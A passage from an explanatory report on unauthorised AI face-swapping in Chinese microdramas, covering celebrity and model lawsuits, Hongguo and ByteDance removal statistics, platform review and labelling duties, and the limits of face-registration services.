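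A Beijing district court heard the case online on 10 November. It had not announced a verdict by 2 December, according to *刘浩存工作室发声明抵制AI换脸，近期有多名艺人就AI“融脸”“换脸”问题公开维权*, an article by the entertainment blogger 毒舌大婊姐 (2026). 市象 mentions that another star, Dilraba Dilmurat, has won a suit over an AI face-swap drama. This may be the Beijing case, whose plaintiff Cao doesn't name.

### What the removal figures count

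Hongguo and ByteDance have published several large figures for removals. They count different things, so adding them together would be a mistake.

The first set of figures dates from 6 April. Xinmin Weekly reports that Hongguo removed 1,718 comic-style dramas in the first quarter for breaking its rules. It also checked 15,000 works for misuse of source material and acted on 670, or about 4.5%. Cao treats the 670 as part of the 1,718 and as cases of facial data used without consent. Hongguo's wording doesn't clearly support either reading, and misused material can include costumes or artwork as well as faces.

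The latest set comes from a notice dated 17 November, five days after Zhao Liying's lawsuit became a trending topic. 观察者网's *红果短剧：针对肖像侵权问题开展专项治理，累计拦截、下架、修复作品43992部* (2026) reprints the notice in full.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,718 | January to March | Comic-style dramas that Hongguo removed for any breach of its rules | Xinmin Weekly |
| 670 of 15,000 | Review reported on 6 April | Works with misused source material; Hongguo removed most of them | Xinmin Weekly; The Star |
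| Over 10,000 | By the end of April | "Low-quality" AI dramas that Hongguo cleared out | IT Times |
| Over 85,000 | Early 2026 to July | Videos that ByteDance removed for unauthorised AI copies of faces and voices | The Next Web |
| 43,992 | To October | Works that Hongguo blocked, removed or had repaired over suspected portrait infringement | 观察者网 |
| Over 90,000 of nearly 800,000 | August to November | Pieces of material that failed a check by their own creators | 观察者网 |
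| About 60% of over 1,500 | April to November | Complaints about portraits that Hongguo upheld | 观察者网 |

ByteDance's figure of 85,000 is a count of videos, and it includes copied voices as well as faces. If each episode counts as one video, it would equal only about 1,400 series of 60 episodes.

Hongguo said it had intercepted 99% of the 43,992 dramas before release, so headlines saying that more than 40,000 were deleted are misleading. That leaves about 440 dramas removed after release, fewer than the roughly 900 complaints Hongguo upheld. Several people may have complained about the same drama, or Hongguo may count some dramas that were briefly online as intercepted.

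The 99% figure also doesn't measure how well the filter works, because it covers only the cases Hongguo knows about. If another 4,000 dramas with copied faces had got through without complaint, the filter would have caught about 91% of the total, but Hongguo would still report 99%. The company admitted in the same notice that blended faces and altered portraits had got past some of its checks.

### Review and labelling duties

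Chinese rules rely mainly on platforms to check low-budget AI microdramas, AFP reports. If a platform skips the mandatory review, the authorities can force the drama offline. If it knows about an infringement and does nothing, the victim can complain to the internet regulator, which can impose penalties. Since April, makers of AI-generated animated dramas have also had to register them. Registration should help someone like Li identify the producer, but in her case it only added a second possible producer.

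IT Times presents the debate over how much a platform should check as a dialogue. One speaker objects that blending in a star's face costs almost nothing, while checking every frame of every upload would be ruinously expensive, and viewers or creators would end up paying for it. The other, a reporter, replies that Hongguo reviews dramas and puts them online itself, so it shouldn't get the "safe harbour" protection given to neutral hosts that remove material after a complaint. Judge Zhao similarly told Cao that platforms can't use the volume of uploads as an excuse.

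Both speakers have a point, but a platform can avoid much of the expense by asking producers where their faces came from. Hongguo asked this about *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, but only after the show had 40 million views. If it asked before release, a producer with no licence and no record of inventing the face would have no proof to upload. Rules that Hongguo published in July partly address this by forbidding the use of copyrighted photographs and original costume designs without permission, IT之家 reports. Because they concern copyright, they would protect the photographer as much as the model.

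Creators must also disclose their use of AI, and Douyin and the video site Bilibili have built their own labelling systems, according to New Lines Magazine's *China's First AI Actor Makes Her Debut*. A label may stop viewers from believing that an actress really performed a scene, but it doesn't show that she agreed to appear. An "AI-generated" label also doesn't free the maker from liability, according to the Beijing News commentary.

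Actors' organisations have also added pressure. On 2 April the Actors' Committee of a national broadcasting association condemned face replacement, voice cloning, the alteration of film footage and the use of actors' images to train AI without permission, according to GMT8 Press' *The China Television Artists Association issued a statement on AI face swapping* (2026). The committee also pledged to support actors who sue, Park reports. Its statement creates no legal duties, and its promise of support does not extend to Christine Li and Baicai, who are not actors.

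On 1 November, the broadcasting regulator began a two-month campaign whose targets include "face theft" and "voice theft", according to *Chinese actress Zhao Liying's lawsuit spotlights AI misuse* (Li, 2026). Four days later, two industry associations published an initiative on blended faces and voices. Complaints have continued, and on 1 December the studio of the actress Liu Haocun said microdrama makers had used her face and voice without permission.

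### Peng Yuchang and blended faces

On 21 November, viewers of an AI short film about various professions noticed that an intern who appears at the end and calls himself a "scapegoat" resembled the actor Peng Yuchang in face, manner and voice. The topic trended on the social network Weibo. That evening, Peng's studio said in a statement that he had never taken part in such films or allowed anyone to use his facial data for training or blending, according to 观察者网's *换脸还没消停 “AI融脸”又来了* (2026).

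The studio demanded that those responsible delete the material, including screenshots and recordings of it. It also wanted platforms to block files with Peng's features and help trace where they came from. That is difficult with a blended face because it may not closely match any original picture.

Some creators apparently adjust faces for this reason. A man who works on AI comic-style dramas told Jimu News that image artists blend in stars' features when clients ask, then alter them slightly if the software rejects the result as too close. Another worker said nearly all characters in such dramas have some features of a celebrity or influencer, though this is one person's impression. Feng Anrong, who runs an AI production team, told Jiang that many of the worst productions are made cheaply in bulk and promoted with paid traffic, so they can bypass the usual review.

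Peng has a good chance of meeting the recognition test because viewers named him unprompted. The lawyer Li Yunkai told Jiang that comments under a video can help show that a person is identifiable. It will be harder for Peng to find out who made the film and prove what they put into it.

If a producer takes 30% of a face from a model with few followers, nobody may recognise her, and then she would have no portrait claim even if she could prove the copying. A personal information claim might suit her better, because it depends on whether the company processed her photograph and doesn't require viewers to recognise her in the result. Taylor Wessing reports that the Beijing Internet Court decided the two face-swap app cases of 2024 on personal information grounds.

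Park reports that a columnist for the Chinese news site The Paper has proposed a similar change to the main test. Courts would trace the source material and ask whether the whole production process was lawful, instead of relying on whether the face is recognizable. This would protect unknown people much better, but only if producers had to keep records.

### Whether registering a face protects it

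Xu Fang, the 21-year-old Shanghai model who refuses to license his face, is suing a fashion brand that he says put his face on pictures of products he never modelled, according to The Next Web. The outcome is not known. He can sue without having registered his face on any platform, because everyone has a portrait right.

Licensing platforms nevertheless offer registration as a form of protection. Wang Jinlin, the model in Guilin who spoke to Sixth Tone, joined ActID partly for this reason. She expected that creators would have to apply through the platform. The law requires producers to get her consent, but not to get it through ActID, and a producer that copies her pictures from social media may never deal with the platform.

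A record of her face could in principle expose unauthorised copies, but ActID would have to search for them in material that is already public, whereas Hongguo can check a drama before release.

*Illustration.* A platform has 10,000 registered faces and compares them with the 300,000 new leading faces from the earlier example.

- Comparisons each month: 10,000 × 300,000 = 3 billion.
- With one false match per million comparisons, staff would have 3,000 false alarms to check.
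- With one per 100 million, they would have 30, but the stricter setting would miss more altered and blended faces.

A large company could manage this, but it is a lot to expect of a platform with so few sales. No known report describes ActID finding an unauthorised copy or getting one removed.

If ActID did find an unauthorized use of a face, it could complain to Hongguo, but so could the person whose face was used. Hongguo has a report button and an email address for such complaints. A dated record with a verified identity might support the complaint, although Li and Baicai could already use their own posts as evidence. Registration could even weaken a later claim for compensation, because the seller will have offered her face at a low price.

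市象 reports that some producers now imitate stars by licensing the faces of ordinary people who look like them, hoping to avoid a claim. The licence shows that the lookalike agreed, but it may not protect the producer if viewers mistake the character for the star.

Face registration would be more useful if faces were checked when a drama is uploaded. Hongguo already warns producers about faces that resemble celebrities, and it could let anyone add their own face to the comparison. People would have to trust ByteDance with their facial data, and the checks would still miss blended faces. But ordinary people would have a chance to stop a drama that copies their face before it is released. Christine Li depended on her fans to notice the copy of her face, and Feng found the copy of hers by chance while scrolling through videos.
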